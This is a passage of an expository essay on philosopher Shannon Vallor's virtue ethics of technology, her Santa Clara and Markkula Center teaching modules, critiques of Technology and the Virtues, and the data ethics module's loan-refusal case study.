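# Shannon Vallor at Santa Clara University: Technology, the Virtues and the Markkula Center's Teaching Materials

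## Who is Shannon Vallor, and what was the tie to the Markkula Center?

Shannon Vallor is an American philosopher of technology who taught at Santa Clara University, in Silicon Valley, from 2003 until moving to the University of Edinburgh in 2020. Vallor's main book from those years, *Technology and the Virtues: A Philosophical Guide to a Future Worth Wanting* (2016), is a work of virtue ethics, which starts from good character and how people form it rather than from rules or outcomes. In it Vallor argues that people must cultivate certain strengths of character to live well with technologies whose effects they cannot foresee. While at Santa Clara, Vallor also wrote free teaching materials for the university's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, first for software engineering courses, later for data science and cybersecurity courses, and then, with two of the center's staff, for technology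 companies.

Unlike the book, the materials were meant for computer science instructors who could spare only a class period or two and company employees who had products to build. The kind of institution publishing the materials partly determined how much moral philosophy could reach these readers.

### A center for practical decisions

Santa Clara, a Jesuit Catholic university, requires every undergraduate to take at least one ethics course. *A University Applied Ethics Center* (Green, DeCosse and colleagues, 2020), an insider history of the Markkula Center, dates its founding to 1986, when the university's president, William Rewak, launched it and appointed the philosophy professor Manuel Velasquez as director. Mike Markkula, then chair of Apple Computer, and Linda Markkula provided the first funding. The university renamed the center after the couple in 1995, according to Santa Clara Magazine's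 *Yes, but is it the right thing to do?*. Markkula told the magazine that the center could not succeed by taking official positions and had to give people a way to think through a dilemma and reach their own decision.

Velasquez's answer was *A Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, a short guide that takes the reader through a decision in steps. It contains five "ethical lenses", the center's term for ethical theories that a person can use together to look at the same decision. In fall 2019 Irina Raicu, who directs the center's internet ethics program, taught the framework, the center's standard tool, to a Santa Clara computer security class. The lenses in that class were utility, rights, fairness or justice, the common good and virtue, according to the center's *What We Are Doing with #EthicalCS at Santa Clara University* (2019).

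That is a smaller place than Vallor gives it in the book. Green and colleagues, who are on the center's staff, write that the center "favors a dilemma-based approach" aimed at solving concrete problems now, over an emphasis on forming character in the long term. They add that the center has a separate program for character formation, which covers character education for schools. They wrote this in 2020, after Vallor had written most of the materials, so the preference may have been long-standing, or it may have come partly from what had worked with engineers and companies.

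By the same account, the center's staff spend roughly 90 percent of their time on work for people outside the university. Its materials are free online. Raicu runs the Internet Ethics program, which began in 2012, and Brian Green, lead author of the 2020 history, runs the Technology Ethics program, which began in 2018.

### Vallor's posts

Vallor earned a doctorate in philosophy at Boston College in 2001 and lectured for two years at the University of San Francisco before coming to Santa Clara. Vallor's first job there was a three-year position teaching philosophy of science, according to *Professor Shannon Vallor*, a profile from Edinburgh Innovations, the University of Edinburgh's commercialization service. Vallor recalled Santa Clara as "a very comfortable place" to work on the role of values in science, which other universities might have discouraged. The early ranks in the table come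 from Vallor's profile page, *About Shannon Vallor*, and the later posts from the *Curriculum Vitae*.

| Years | Post |
|---|---|
| 2003–2006 | Lecturer in philosophy, Santa Clara |
| 2006–2012 | Assistant professor, Santa Clara |
| From 2012 | Associate professor, Santa Clara |
| 2015–2017 | President, Society for Philosophy and Technology |
| 2016–2018 | William J. Rewak Professor, Santa Clara |
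| 2018–2020 | Regis and Dianne McKenna Professor, Santa Clara |
| 2018–2020 | AI ethicist and visiting research scientist, Google |
| From 2020 | Baillie Gifford Professor in the Ethics of Data and Artificial Intelligence, Edinburgh |

Sources differ on when Vallor's time in the Rewak chair ended. Santa Clara University's *Endowed Professorships* gives 2017, while the curriculum vitae gives 2018. Both agree on the McKenna chair, which the university reserves for a full professor with expertise in science, technology and society. Vallor was also chair of the philosophy department by May 2016, when Raicu, in *Virtue Ethics on the Cusp of Virtual Reality*, reported on a campus talk about the forthcoming book.

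Vallor worked for Google while holding the Santa Clara professorship. The work began in July 2018 with consulting for Google Cloud, where Vallor helped set up reviews of products against Google's published AI principles. According to Google Research's *Shannon Vallor*, this grew into a visiting researcher's post in December 2018, in which Vallor wrote workshops and self-service ethics training for Google's staff. In the same years, the center was offering its own training materials to the technology industry.

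In February 2020 Vallor became the first holder of the Edinburgh chair, funded by the investment firm Baillie Gifford, according to the University of Edinburgh's announcement, *Ethics of data and AI are focus of appointment*. The post came with a new postgraduate program in the ethics of data and AI. Vallor now co-directs Edinburgh's Centre for Technomoral Futures. "Technomoral" is a central term in the 2016 book.

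### Faculty scholar and author

Vallor taught in Santa Clara's philosophy department and was a faculty scholar at the center, a title for professors from across the university who help with the center's events, commentary and projects. More than seventy people held the title in 2020, so it doesn't by itself imply great influence. Vallor did more than the title usually required. Vallor was also a member of the center's Internet Ethics Advisory Group by 2016, according to Santa Clara University's *Shannon Vallor Awarded Rewak Professorship*.

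In 2019 Santa Clara won a grant from Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser, to build ethics into its undergraduate computer science courses. Vallor sat on the project's steering committee with computing faculty and three of the center's staff, including Raicu and Green. This committee is easy to confuse with the Faculty Steering Committee that the center has had separately, which helped develop the center's own policy.

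For the Mozilla project, Vallor drew up ten possible learning outcomes, which suggest what a virtue ethicist thought a computing course could achieve. Students should be able to tell an ethical issue from a merely legal or technical one, identify the people with a stake in a design, apply a general framework to a case, and defend a technical choice with sound reasons. The list includes virtue among the concepts and theories students should know how to apply, but becoming more honest or courageous is not one of the outcomes. Vallor had noted that assessment specialists usually define learning outcomes as measurable gains, and a change of character over one academic quarter would be very hard to measure. The list may therefore reflect the limits of a course more than Vallor's view of what ethics education is for.

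Vallor had contact with engineers through teaching as well as committees. Vallor's course list includes "Sustainable Energy and Ethics in Engineering", which has an engineering course number, along with philosophy of technology, philosophy of science and phenomenology (the philosophical study of experience as people live it).

The writing for the center began in March 2013. Privacy specialists were then urging companies to build privacy into products from the start, and the center's staff reasoned that engineers would have to do this work. Green and colleagues explain that Santa Clara already had a long-running course in software engineering ethics, so the new materials were for other universities, where instructors might lack the time or support to write their own. Vallor drafted "An Introduction to Software Engineering Ethics", and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan also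 played an important part in it. The module fills one to three class periods of an ordinary programming course, and the engineering professor leads the discussion. The center's staff called this "a leap of faith", and it meant limiting the philosophy to what a teacher with no training in ethics could explain.

The center put the module online in July 2013, three years before *Technology and the Virtues* came out. Vallor was working on the teaching materials and the book at the same time, so the materials were not a simplified version of a finished book. In 2018 the center added Vallor's modules on data ethics and cybersecurity ethics, and then the toolkit for technology companies, which Vallor wrote with Green and Raicu.

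### Three ways to judge a small lie

Suppose you have promised to help a friend move house on Saturday. That morning you do not feel like going, and you think of sending a message to say you are ill. Your friend will probably never find out.

A utilitarian judges the message by its effect on total happiness. The theory goes back to the British philosophers Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, who held that the right act is the available one that promises the most happiness for everyone it affects. Here, a utilitarian weighs your free Saturday and your relief against the friend's extra hours of carrying boxes, the chance that the lie comes out, and the harm to the friendship if it does. If four other people have already turned up to help, the lie might even produce more happiness than the truth. The judgment depends on the facts and on how well you can predict them.

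Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, proposed a test that doesn't require such a sum. You ask whether you could will that everyone in a similar position act on the same principle. Vallor (2016), in *Envisioning the good life In the 21st century and beyond*, the introduction to her book, uses this case of lying whenever it would spare one trouble. If everyone did that, nobody would believe a message pleading illness, including yours. You cannot will the principle for everyone and still rely on it yourself, so the lie is wrong no matter how many helpers have turned up.

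A virtue ethicist considers the character of the person holding the phone, asking what someone honest and considerate would do and how people become like that. They do so largely through habit. Sending a convenient excuse or an awkward truth makes it easier to do the same next time, and a person of settled honesty is hardly tempted to lie. People also learn by studying and imitating a moral exemplar, such as an aunt who always turned up when she had said she would and said so plainly when she could not. Philosophers call the deliberate, lifelong version of this practice moral self-cultivation.

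Even if you are honest, you still have to decide what to write. If the friend has nobody else, you should probably go, even if you are tired. If there is plenty of help, you might say truthfully that you are worn out and offer to come on Sunday to unpack. If you are staying at home because of a private grief, you can say only that you are unable to come, since being honest doesn't require telling everything. Practical wisdom is the trained ability to see what a particular situation requires, including when no rule fits. Virtue ethicists hold that the other virtues go wrong without it.

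The utilitarian and the Kantian each offer a procedure that a student could apply to the message in a few minutes. Virtue ethics gives a less definite verdict on the single case and prescribes years of training, so it is by far the hardest of the three to fit into a class period. The idea of training was familiar at the center, where Santa Clara Magazine reported a refrain that ethics is like a muscle, which will serve you when you need it if you keep it in shape. But the center hoped people would make a process for making decisions routine, whereas a virtue ethicist wants the training to change what a person notices and cares about before any process starts.

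In a January 2019 interview, Jeff Kampfe, then a Santa Clara student, asked Vallor what virtues make a good data scientist, and Vallor put humility first. According to Kampfe's account in *On Data Ethics*, Vallor said a humble data scientist knows what the tools cannot measure or control and expects to make mistakes, some of them harmful. Vallor was describing someone who would look for errors without needing a checklist as a reminder.

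### The papers and the classroom behind the book

Vallor had been asking such questions about particular technologies for years before the book. She wrote about social networking and the virtues in a 2010 paper, robots that look after people in *Carebots and Caregivers* (2011), and online friendship in *Flourishing on Facebook* (2012). Two papers from 2013 and 2014 covered military robots and the virtues of soldiers, and *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015) discussed how machines might weaken or strengthen people's moral skills.

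The worry about lost skill follows from the role of habit. If people become caring partly by looking after someone, a robot that takes over that work leaves them with less practice. A utilitarian who counted only how well the patient fared could miss that loss.

In the introduction, Vallor also traces the book to the classroom. It came from a "deep moral concern for the future of human character", which grew over many years of watching new digital technology change students' habits and Vallor's own. Vallor remembers students greeting the subject with gratitude, "even desperation", rather than dismissing it as technophobia. They wanted to talk about what their devices were doing to their happiness, health and character, often without their understanding or choice. This is a teacher's recollection, not a survey, and students who take a philosophy course may be more open than most to such a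 conversation. It does fit the largely educational remedy Vallor proposes in the same chapter, which is for families, schools and communities to deliberately cultivate the "technomoral virtues". This is Vallor's name for familiar strengths of character, such as honesty and courage, adapted to life with new technologies.

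## What does "Technology and the Virtues" argue, and does the argument hold?

Vallor's case for the technomoral virtues begins with the claim that tools change what people have to decide, because they make some actions easy and others hard. Vallor's example is the bow and arrow, which let hunters kill animals from a safe distance and let anyone kill a human rival the same way. Philosophers call such a possibility for action an affordance. Since people now depend on technical systems for almost everything, Vallor concludes that deciding how to live well includes deciding which technologies to live with, and how.

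Aristotle, Confucius and the Buddha could assume that their pupils' children would face much the same choices as their pupils, but Vallor thinks nobody can assume this today. Predicting which devices engineers will build is much easier than predicting what people will do with them and how customs and institutions will change in response. She calls our growing inability to foresee how technologies and social life will change together "acute technosocial opacity". This inability is a problem for ethics because few people follow an ideal until they can picture the better life it would bring.

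### Why a Kantian and a utilitarian get stuck

Kant's test of universal willing works well on a false excuse to a friend, because anyone can picture a world in which nobody believes excuses. Vallor asks how a Kantian would judge a future in which surveillance tools record everything everyone does. The Kantian must know what will happen to the recordings, who will control them and who will see them before willing or rejecting that future.

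Many people could will that everyone live in a city where cameras keep their footage for a day and only a judge can open it. Far fewer could will this if employers and insurers could buy the footage and keep it for life. Recording is pervasive in both cases, and a council voting on the cameras today can't tell which it is choosing, because the owners and the law may change once the cameras are up.

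A Kantian can partly answer this objection by narrowing the principle, for instance to recording only for a stated purpose. Another of Kant's formulas forbids treating people merely as means, and secretly selling someone's footage seems wrong under it whatever happens in the future. In the book's introduction, Vallor discusses only the test of universal willing. Her argument is therefore strong against using that test to choose between whole technological futures, but weaker against using Kantian ethics to make a particular decision.

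Utilitarians need probabilities, and Vallor thinks none are available. Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the planet's climate, might prevent a catastrophe or cause one, and nobody knows enough to put reliable odds on either. She adds that Mill thought utilitarianism was practicable only because people had centuries of experience of what produces happiness in the world they knew. That experience becomes less useful the faster the world changes. A utilitarian can reply that a rough estimate is still better than none, which is fair for small decisions but a weak defense when a possible outcome is the end of all worthwhile life.

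Vallor argues that if nobody can see far ahead, people should train themselves to cope with whatever they meet. No ethical theory can make the future clear, so she offers a more modest strategy for living with uncertainty, "the philosophical equivalent of a blind man's cane". It is meant to help people notice hazards in time, even though they still can't see far ahead.

### Three traditions, seven practices, twelve virtues

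Vallor looks for a structure that ancient ethical traditions share, rather than trying to revive any of them whole. Aristotle defended slavery and thought women inferior, and the Buddha taught that women would find enlightenment harder to reach. According to *Cultivating Technomoral Interrelations* (2018), a review of the book, Aristotelians, Confucians and Buddhists all have some idea of the highest human good and of what human beings are generally like. They all think of virtues as states of character that people cultivate, and they all lay down a practical path for doing so.

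The traditions also correct one another. Aristotle supplies the account of practical wisdom, and of virtue as the right measure between too much and too little. In a 2018 reply to her critics, Vallor says that Confucian thought makes up for Aristotle's lack of interest in family life, and Buddhist thought for his inattention to suffering and vulnerability. One critic, Emily McRae, had asked whether the Buddhist material was merely an ornament on an Aristotelian project. Vallor answered that it widens the range of good lives a Western reader can imagine. She cites a Buddhist story in which the Buddha, in a former life, gives away his wife and children. She says the story loosens the listener's fixed ideas about what compassion could demand, though nobody is meant to copy it.

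The traditions agree more closely on some points than on others. In *Yesterday's Virtue Ethicists Meet Tomorrow's High Tech* (2018), another of the critiques, Howard Curzer could not find in Aristotle any call to extend moral concern to more and more beings. Vallor admitted that her reading of Aristotle on this point was speculative, but wrote that if it failed, so much the worse for Aristotle.

Vallor draws seven elements of moral self-cultivation from the comparison. The explanations below follow *Shannon Vallor's "technomoral virtues"*, an online summary that quotes the book at length.

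| Element | What a person does |
|---|---|
| Moral habituation | Repeats right or nearly right acts, guided by exemplars, until they come easily and even give pleasure |
| Relational understanding | Judges what to do as a particular parent, friend or colleague, rather than as an impartial observer |
| Reflective self-examination | Compares daily conduct with personal ideals and learns where the weak spots are |
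| Intentional self-direction of moral development | Takes responsibility for his or her own character and comes to want a good life for its own sake |
| Perceptual attention to moral salience | Notices which facts of a situation matter morally, and why |
| Prudential judgment | Chooses well among the available means to a good end |
| Appropriate extension of moral concern | Cares about the right beings, at the right time and to the right degree |

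Habituation comes first because the other practices depend on it. Vallor considers the extension of concern the hardest to cultivate, and suggests one exercise for it, a Buddhist meditation in which a person imagines changing places with someone else. She also admits that classical writers said too little about how people learn to notice what matters. This is an awkward gap, since people cannot judge a problem they fail to notice.

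Vallor intends the practices to produce twelve technomoral virtues: courage, honesty, justice, humility, self-control, care, empathy, civility, perspective, flexibility, magnanimity, and technomoral wisdom, which unifies the other eleven. She offers the list as a starting point that others may extend.

Vallor defines honesty as respect for the truth combined with skill in expressing that respect under technological conditions. The skill is the harder part, because an honest person has to distinguish between uses of the same software without a rule that mentions the difference. A man who retouches his holiday photographs before posting them probably deceives nobody who knows the custom, but if he retouches photographs of a flat he wants to let, he deceives every tenant who answers the advertisement.

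Vallor defines courage as a settled disposition to fear and hope intelligently about what new technologies may bring. An engineer with too little fear releases a face-recognition system without asking who will use it to find whom, while one with too much refuses all such work, including a tool that might help find missing children. A courageous engineer fears the right things to the right extent and has enough hope to keep working toward a better design.

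### How can people without wisdom see that they lack it?

Vallor calls the obvious difficulty with her proposal a "bootstrapping problem". Schools, families and governments would have to put large resources into moral education, and soon. But the failings this education should correct also keep many people from seeing how serious the danger is. Others see the danger but expect more technology to fix it. Vallor objects that the people who design, sell and use the new technology will be no wiser than those who caused the danger.

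Vallor's solution is to improve moral and technical skill in small steps, each building on the other. Teachers use old methods, such as habit, example and reflection, to make some people want better technology. Those people design and adopt tools that encourage better habits. The better habits make the tools' users more discerning, and they in turn ask for better tools.

This works if wisdom comes in degrees, as it plausibly does, because people then need only be a little wiser than their surroundings require to begin. But nothing in the mechanism ensures that wisdom grows. Tools that wear down attention produce users who demand more of the same, and that cycle is already ahead. Vallor needs to explain why growth in wisdom should outpace this decline, and her appeal to schools and institutions assumes that somebody with money and authority already wants it to.

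### Robots that take over the hard part

The last part of the book applies the framework to four technologies. On social media, Vallor suggests studying people who have fitted it into a healthy life and redesigning habits and platforms to match. On surveillance, she compares constant monitoring, including people's logging of their own sleep and steps, with the older ideal of an examined life, and argues that this ideal should govern the monitoring. On human enhancement, she asks people to consider what they want freedom for before choosing how to alter their bodies.

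Vallor's treatment of robots has drawn the most argument. It rests on her earlier idea of moral deskilling. Sociologists use "deskilling" for what happened to machinists when factories bought automated tools and no longer needed their craft. In *The Future of Military Virtue*, Vallor (2013) applied the word to moral skill, arguing that people who hand over hard moral decisions lose the practice that made them good at such decisions.

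Suppose an army has machines decide, in place of soldiers, whether to fire on someone, and keeps a human supervisor who can veto each decision. The supervisor may have a fraction of a second for each veto and dozens or hundreds of machines to watch. Even with more time, the supervisor would need to know what a good decision looks like. People learn this by making many such decisions, getting some wrong and having someone more expert correct them. Once machines make all the decisions, the next generation of supervisors will not have had this practice.

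Vallor grants, for the sake of argument, that the machines might choose targets better than the best-trained soldiers. She still sees a loss, because an army whose members have no skill in restraint has given up part of what separates soldiers from mercenaries. She would confine automation to tasks where human judgment is consistently and gravely bad, and elsewhere use artificial intelligence to show soldiers morally important facts they might miss. She doubts that education could replace the practice soldiers would lose, because studying ethics textbooks, she writes, doesn't by itself produce skillful moral action. She published this in June 2013, a month before the Markkula Center put her software engineering module online, so she is unlikely to have expected a few class periods to make engineers virtuous.

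The argument about care is similar, but it leaves more room for a good outcome. Vallor (2011), in *Carebots and Caregivers*, examined how robots might affect the people who give care as well as those who receive it. A robot that lifts a frail father out of bed may leave his daughter with the strength to be patient with him. A robot that does everything may leave her with no reason to visit, so she never learns to stay with someone who is frightened or in pain. In the book, Vallor draws on the Confucian philosopher Mengzi's idea that there are troubles a good person will not avoid. Curzer objected that the more technology takes over caring, the less people need the virtue of care. Vallor flatly rejected this, though she agreed that care robots might increase human caring if people design, use and regulate them well.

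Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, criticizes the military version of Vallor's argument. He argues that Vallor must be treating courage in war as a separate kind of virtue that soldiers can learn only in war. If it is ordinary courage in a harsh setting, he says, a decent person already has most of it before going to war. His example, whom Vallor also admires, is Hugh Thompson, the American helicopter pilot who in 1968 landed between fleeing villagers and advancing American troops to stop the massacre at My Lai. Thompson had grown up in a family that denounced racism, and had been a Boy Scout and active in his church. Hovd adds that if only war could teach the right judgment, civilians would be unfit to oversee an army.

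Hovd is persuasive about where Thompson's courage came from, but his objection to the point about supervisors is weaker. A good upbringing may teach an operator that killing civilians is wrong without helping the operator recognize civilians on a screen in half a second. Hovd would call that ability a practical skill and Vallor would call it part of a moral skill, but either way people need practice to acquire it.

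Vallor said in 2013 that how often moral deskilling happens is a question of fact, and there is still little evidence. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found mainly conceptual and narrative work, along with one quasi-experimental classroom study that reported a modest effect. The worry has spread from weapons to everyday AI. Charles Ess, a scholar of digital media ethics, wrote in April 2025 that AI systems were undermining people's chances to acquire and practice virtues at all. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) is more hopeful. It argues that people who watch for the decay of their own capacities may lose some technical skills but improve their judgment, though this is also conjecture so far.

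### Benjamin Huff's objections

In a 2017 review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Benjamin Huff admired the book but thought Vallor had exaggerated what was new. He pointed out that technology has always shaped character, and that the move from farms to factories broke up families and communities long before smartphones. Vallor herself says that human practices have always been bound up with tools, but she thinks the scale is new, since nations depend on each other as never before and a few people's choices can harm the whole planet. Huff grants that the pace of change is now unusual. His objection makes Vallor's argument somewhat less urgent but doesn't undermine its reasoning, because if our great-grandparents couldn't foresee their future either, they had the same reason to train their character.

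Huff also found the list of virtues untidy. An Aristotelian might say that flexibility and perspective are features of every virtue, because an inflexible honesty or a courage without perspective is defective. Raicu had asked in 2016 whether the virtues overlap. Vallor can answer that she never claimed the list was complete or tidy, and Huff thinks its looseness may help people notice things they would miss with a stricter scheme. He proposes adding discretion about what one shares and resolve in the face of other people's moral views. The untidiness is a minor fault in a work of philosophy, but it is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to teach or assess the virtues one at a time.

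His complaint that the content stays abstract is more serious. Vallor defines honesty in general terms and leaves most of what it requires to be worked out. She does this on purpose, because she thinks no single way of life is best, even within one culture, and the traditions agree far more on the need for practice than on what to practice. Even Graeff (2024), who calls it the best book on technology ethics in *Technology and the Virtues book review*, warns that it won't tell you what to do in a specific dilemma.

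Designers who wanted specifics have turned to other sources. *Design Patterns for the Common Good* (2025) credits Vallor with popularizing virtue ethics for new technology, but the virtues in its worked example come from Catholic social teaching. *Is It Possible to Make Chatbots Virtuous?* (2026) applies the same method to language models. Its researchers took their definitions of the virtues from Vatican sources, wrote five design patterns and interviewed people about them without telling them which virtue each pattern was meant to embody. The interviews collected opinions on the patterns but did not test whether a chatbot changes anyone's character. The choice of source supports Huff, because designers found in a single tradition the detail that a framework built to suit three could not supply.

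Huff's last objection is that a global ethic is unattainable. Christians, Muslims, liberals and Marxists have all tried to unite the world around shared principles, and none has succeeded. People also need exemplars they trust, and trust grows in communities that modern life has been breaking up. An otherwise warm review in Front Porch Republic similarly argues that people form virtues in person and locally. Huff would settle for a shared vocabulary in which different cultures can discuss virtue. Vallor comes close to this in her 2018 reply, where she compares her hope to the Federation in *Star Trek*, whose members share some civic virtues and keep their own customs. But a shared vocabulary only lets people argue with each other. To act together on climate change, one of the problems Vallor wants a global ethic for, they would also have to agree on some of the answers.

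### If nobody is sure what honesty looks like

Huff quotes the book's admission that people "have never been less certain what honesty as a virtue looks like". If so, opacity is a problem for virtue ethics too, because inherited habits, like the inherited experience Mill appeals to, become less useful as the world changes. People learn honesty by imitating someone honest, and a role model whose habits formed before social media may be a poor guide to retouched photographs and anonymous accounts.

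Curzer took the difficulty further, arguing that if conditions change fast enough, no stable habit has time to form. Vallor called this a legitimate concern. She replied that people will need habits of improvisation, but that there may be a limit to how fluid a habit can become and still be a habit. If so, she argued, there should also be a limit to how quickly technology disrupts social life. This is a large concession, because she had proposed training character on the grounds that the future is hard to foresee, and that training now depends on somebody slowing the change down.

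Virtue ethics keeps an advantage in small matters. A person unsure whether it is honest to send a condolence letter that a chatbot drafted can ask whom it might mislead, mention the help, and do it differently next time. None of this requires a forecast. Kantians and utilitarians can correct themselves too, but virtue ethicists train the habit of noticing and adjusting. The advantage shrinks where the harm comes decades later and nobody can undo it, as with geoengineering and inherited genetic changes, which are among the cases Vallor used to show that the other theories fail.

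### Character, power and law

Oxford University Press advertises the book by claiming that we need better humans as well as better technologies. *Cultivating Technomoral Interrelations* reasonably objects that some companies make their money from people who are not mindful, and will resist any effort to change them. Philosophers who take Vallor's ideas to executives and officials would need far more power and oversight authority than they have. A virtuous engineer whose employer profits from distraction can protest or resign, but the employer can hire someone else.

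Recent writers on deskilling have also shifted their focus from individuals to their surroundings. Ferdman (2025), in *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, describes "capacity-hostile environments", in which AI hinders people from developing their abilities. Hovd compares deskilling to a rule change in basketball, which can make a player's best skill useless although the player has not changed. He thinks armies are more likely to lose moral skill through changes in what the institution can do than through the decay of each soldier's character. On either view, telling people to cultivate themselves addresses only part of the problem.

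Vallor largely agrees. The book's introduction already calls for institutions to support the virtues, and in the 2018 reply she writes that cultivating ourselves as individuals "is not going to suffice" for systems that span continents. She welcomed a proposal by another critic, Don Howard, to study civic virtues, including the habit of questioning a community's aims. The argument still supports the claim that good character is necessary for living well with technology, since people must see when to write, apply and change laws. It does not support the stronger claim that character is the main remedy without an account of institutions, which Vallor had only sketched. She asked whether a company could have moral courage beyond that of its employees when it may have no feelings or motives to train, and said she was unsure.

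## What does the data ethics module teach, and where is virtue ethics in it?

Vallor wrote the data ethics module for data science students who might never take a philosophy course. It is 63 pages long, with many pages left largely blank for students to write in answers. She took its plan from an earlier module that she and Narayanan had written for programmers.

### From programming classes to data science

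American engineering programs have had to cover ethics since 2000 to keep their accreditation. But Raicu, in *The Revised Version of "Introduction to Software Engineering Ethics" Is Now Live*, complained that most students met the subject in a separate course, if at all, and that the cases there often had little to do with software. The standard examples were the Challenger space shuttle and the fire-prone Ford Pinto. Vallor and Narayanan (2015), in *An Introduction to Software Engineering Ethics*, offered cases from software. In one, retold in Santa Clara Magazine's *Who’s responsible for tech industry ethics?* (2014), a father's bank loses his daughter's college deposit through a software fault. The bank needs weeks to investigate, he has no other money, and she doesn't start college that fall.

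Seven schools signed on to use the module in the month of its release, according to Pacific Standard's *Should All Software Engineers Be Required to Take an Ethics Course?*. By June 2014, 21 colleges and universities were using the center's internet ethics materials, including some in India and Uganda. Raicu reported in *New Teaching Modules on Data Ethics and Cybersecurity Ethics* that by February 2018 more than 100 instructors in the United States and 16 other countries had obtained permission to use the module. These are counts of permissions, so an instructor who borrowed one case study counts as much as one who taught the whole text.

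Encouraged by the response, the center published the data and cybersecurity modules early in 2018. Accenture Labs, part of the consulting firm Accenture, paid for the work on both. Anna Lauren Hoffmann, who studies data and ethics at the University of Washington, commented on a draft of the data module. *An Introduction to Cybersecurity Ethics* (Vallor, 2018) keeps the format of a reading, homework and case studies, but is written for future security staff.

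### A refused loan, in five parts

The first case study in *An Introduction to Data Ethics* (Vallor, 2018) is about Fred and Tamara, a married couple who want to open a restaurant. He trained at a prestigious culinary school, she is an accomplished accountant, and consultants have told them they should easily get a loan. Their bank uses software that draws on profiles from hundreds of data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. The profiles include the couple's record of paying bills, but also their relatives' genetic health risks, the books they read, and guesses about their race and, from drugstore purchases, their illnesses. Some of this is wrong. The software rates them a "moderate-to-high risk" and the bank refuses the loan. The loan officer doesn't know why, the software company won't say, and an appeal would only run the same data through the same program.

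Vallor uses the case of Fred and Tamara as an exercise for Part One, on harms and benefits. The later parts have their own cases, but a student can apply all five parts to this one.

In Part One, a harm is ethically significant if it has a substantial possibility of affecting someone's chances of a good life. Losing the restaurant meets this test, unlike getting a Pepsi instead of a Coke. Vallor groups the harms of data work under privacy and security, fairness and justice, and transparency and autonomy. The couple may have suffered all of these. Strangers have pried into their family's health, their race may have counted against them, and they don't know why they were refused, so they can't correct anything before trying another bank. Students must also identify the good such a system could do. A bank that predicts defaults more accurately might lend to people a loan officer would have turned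 down on a hunch.

Part Two turns the harms into questions for people who handle data, under eight headings. The table applies each heading to the loan.

| Challenge | A question for the bank or its supplier |
|---|---|
| Collection and use | Did people buying medicine agree to let a lender know? |
| Storage and security | Who could steal these profiles, and when do we delete them? |
| Data hygiene and relevance | How much is wrong, and does taste in films predict repayment? |
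| Harmful bias | Is a zip code standing in for race? |
| Validation and testing | Has anyone compared the scores with loans that people later repaid? |
| Human accountability | Who has to answer when an applicant appeals? |
| Training of users | Does the loan officer know when to distrust a score? |
| Personal, social and business impacts | What happens to a town if every bank in it buys this software? |

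Part Three explains why data workers have duties to strangers. Vallor argues that the public gives professionals respect and power because they supply something everyone needs, and that professionals must keep earning both. Students learn to list the stakeholders, everyone an action might affect, and to weigh what each has at stake. A programmer's wish to skip a tedious check for errors counts for little against the couple's livelihood. The bank's interest in being repaid counts for more, but accurate data would serve that interest too.

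Part Four introduces three ethical theories. A virtue ethicist would ask what a fair and honest loan officer does when the software gives a low score to an applicant with a good business plan. Practical wisdom might mean seeing that the application needs a second look, even though no bank rule requires one. A utilitarian would add up the effects on all applicants and might keep the software despite a few bad refusals. A Kantian would ask whether the bank's managers could accept secret scores with no appeal as a rule for everyone, including themselves.

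Part Five lists fourteen best practices for data work. Several would have helped the couple: collecting only the data you need, making a named person responsible for each stage, and holding a "pre-mortem", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out how. The module then gives five habits for living well in general. A loan officer in the habit of moral imagination would picture Fred and Tamara taking the phone call, and if he also trusted in his own moral strength, he might challenge the score in front of his manager.

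One of the fourteen practices, checking whether a system hurts some groups more than others, is harder to follow than Vallor suggests. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and 40 in group A would default but only 20 in group B. The software rejects 40 people in A, of whom 30 would default, and 20 in B, of whom 15 would. In both groups, three-quarters of the people rejected would have defaulted, and the software catches three-quarters of the defaulters. But it wrongly rejects one in six of the reliable borrowers in A, compared with one in sixteen in B. Colando and Hardin (2023), in *Philosophy within Data Science Ethics Courses*, explain that when groups differ in their underlying rates, no algorithm can equalize all three of these measures. They illustrate this with COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Vallor cites the journalists who found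 racial bias in such predictions but leaves out the dispute over what fairness requires. Students therefore learn to look for unequal effects, but not that they may have to choose which inequality to accept.

The other cases are mostly real and cover Facebook's attempt to alter the moods of almost 700,000 users, language software that linked African American names with unpleasant words, researchers who published data from about 68,000 profiles on the dating site OkCupid, and a program meant to detect sexual orientation from photographs. In the last exercise, students invent a data project and work out its risks. If nobody could carry it out ethically, they must propose a better one.

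### Where the virtue ethics is

The module opens with the broadly Aristotelian idea that ethics is the attempt to find out how best to live. Vallor then judges technologies by whether they help or hinder people in living well, as she does in the book. But starting from that idea doesn't commit a student to virtue ethics, since a utilitarian cares about good lives too. Vallor refers readers to the capabilities approach for her list of what people need. This theory judges how well people live by what they are actually able to do and be.

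Vallor comes closer to the book near the end of Part Two, where she asks whether a data practice might damage the "moral and intellectual habits" of the people it affects. The question puts her worry about moral deskilling in a form that a project team could use. For example, a loan officer who only reads out scores gets no practice in judging applicants and may be unable to tell when a score is absurd. But the question is one of dozens, and no case study covers it.

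In Part Three, Vallor asks students which character traits and habits distinguish the data professionals who will benefit the public most. In Part Four, she puts virtue ethics first and draws three lessons from it: people have a duty to work on their character, they should look to exemplary people for standards, and they should cultivate practical wisdom throughout their lives. Students then name someone they consider a model of moral excellence and three virtues that matter for data workers. Of the module's 46 numbered questions, eight concern the character of the student or of data workers.

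She then covers utilitarian and rule-based ethics, says that all three theories have limits, and asks what each captures best. The module leaves out the book's argument that utilitarian and rule-based ethics fail when nobody can foresee what a technology will do. Vallor does tell students that the effects of technology are hard to predict and that the law lags behind. But she concludes that technical experts must get better at anticipating those effects, and advises them to ask where their data might be in five or ten years. A reader of the book might reply that often nobody can know. Her advice to keep watching the results and correcting mistakes fits the book better, because it doesn't depend on a forecast.

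The five closing habits are the nearest thing in the module to the book's seven elements of moral self-cultivation.

| Habit in the module | Nearest element in the book | How close is the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | Reflective self-examination | Very close |
| Looking for moral exemplars | Moral habituation | Partial: models to copy, but no program of repeated practice |
| Moral imagination | Extension of moral concern, attention to moral salience | Close: students picture harm to distant strangers and so notice duties they had missed |
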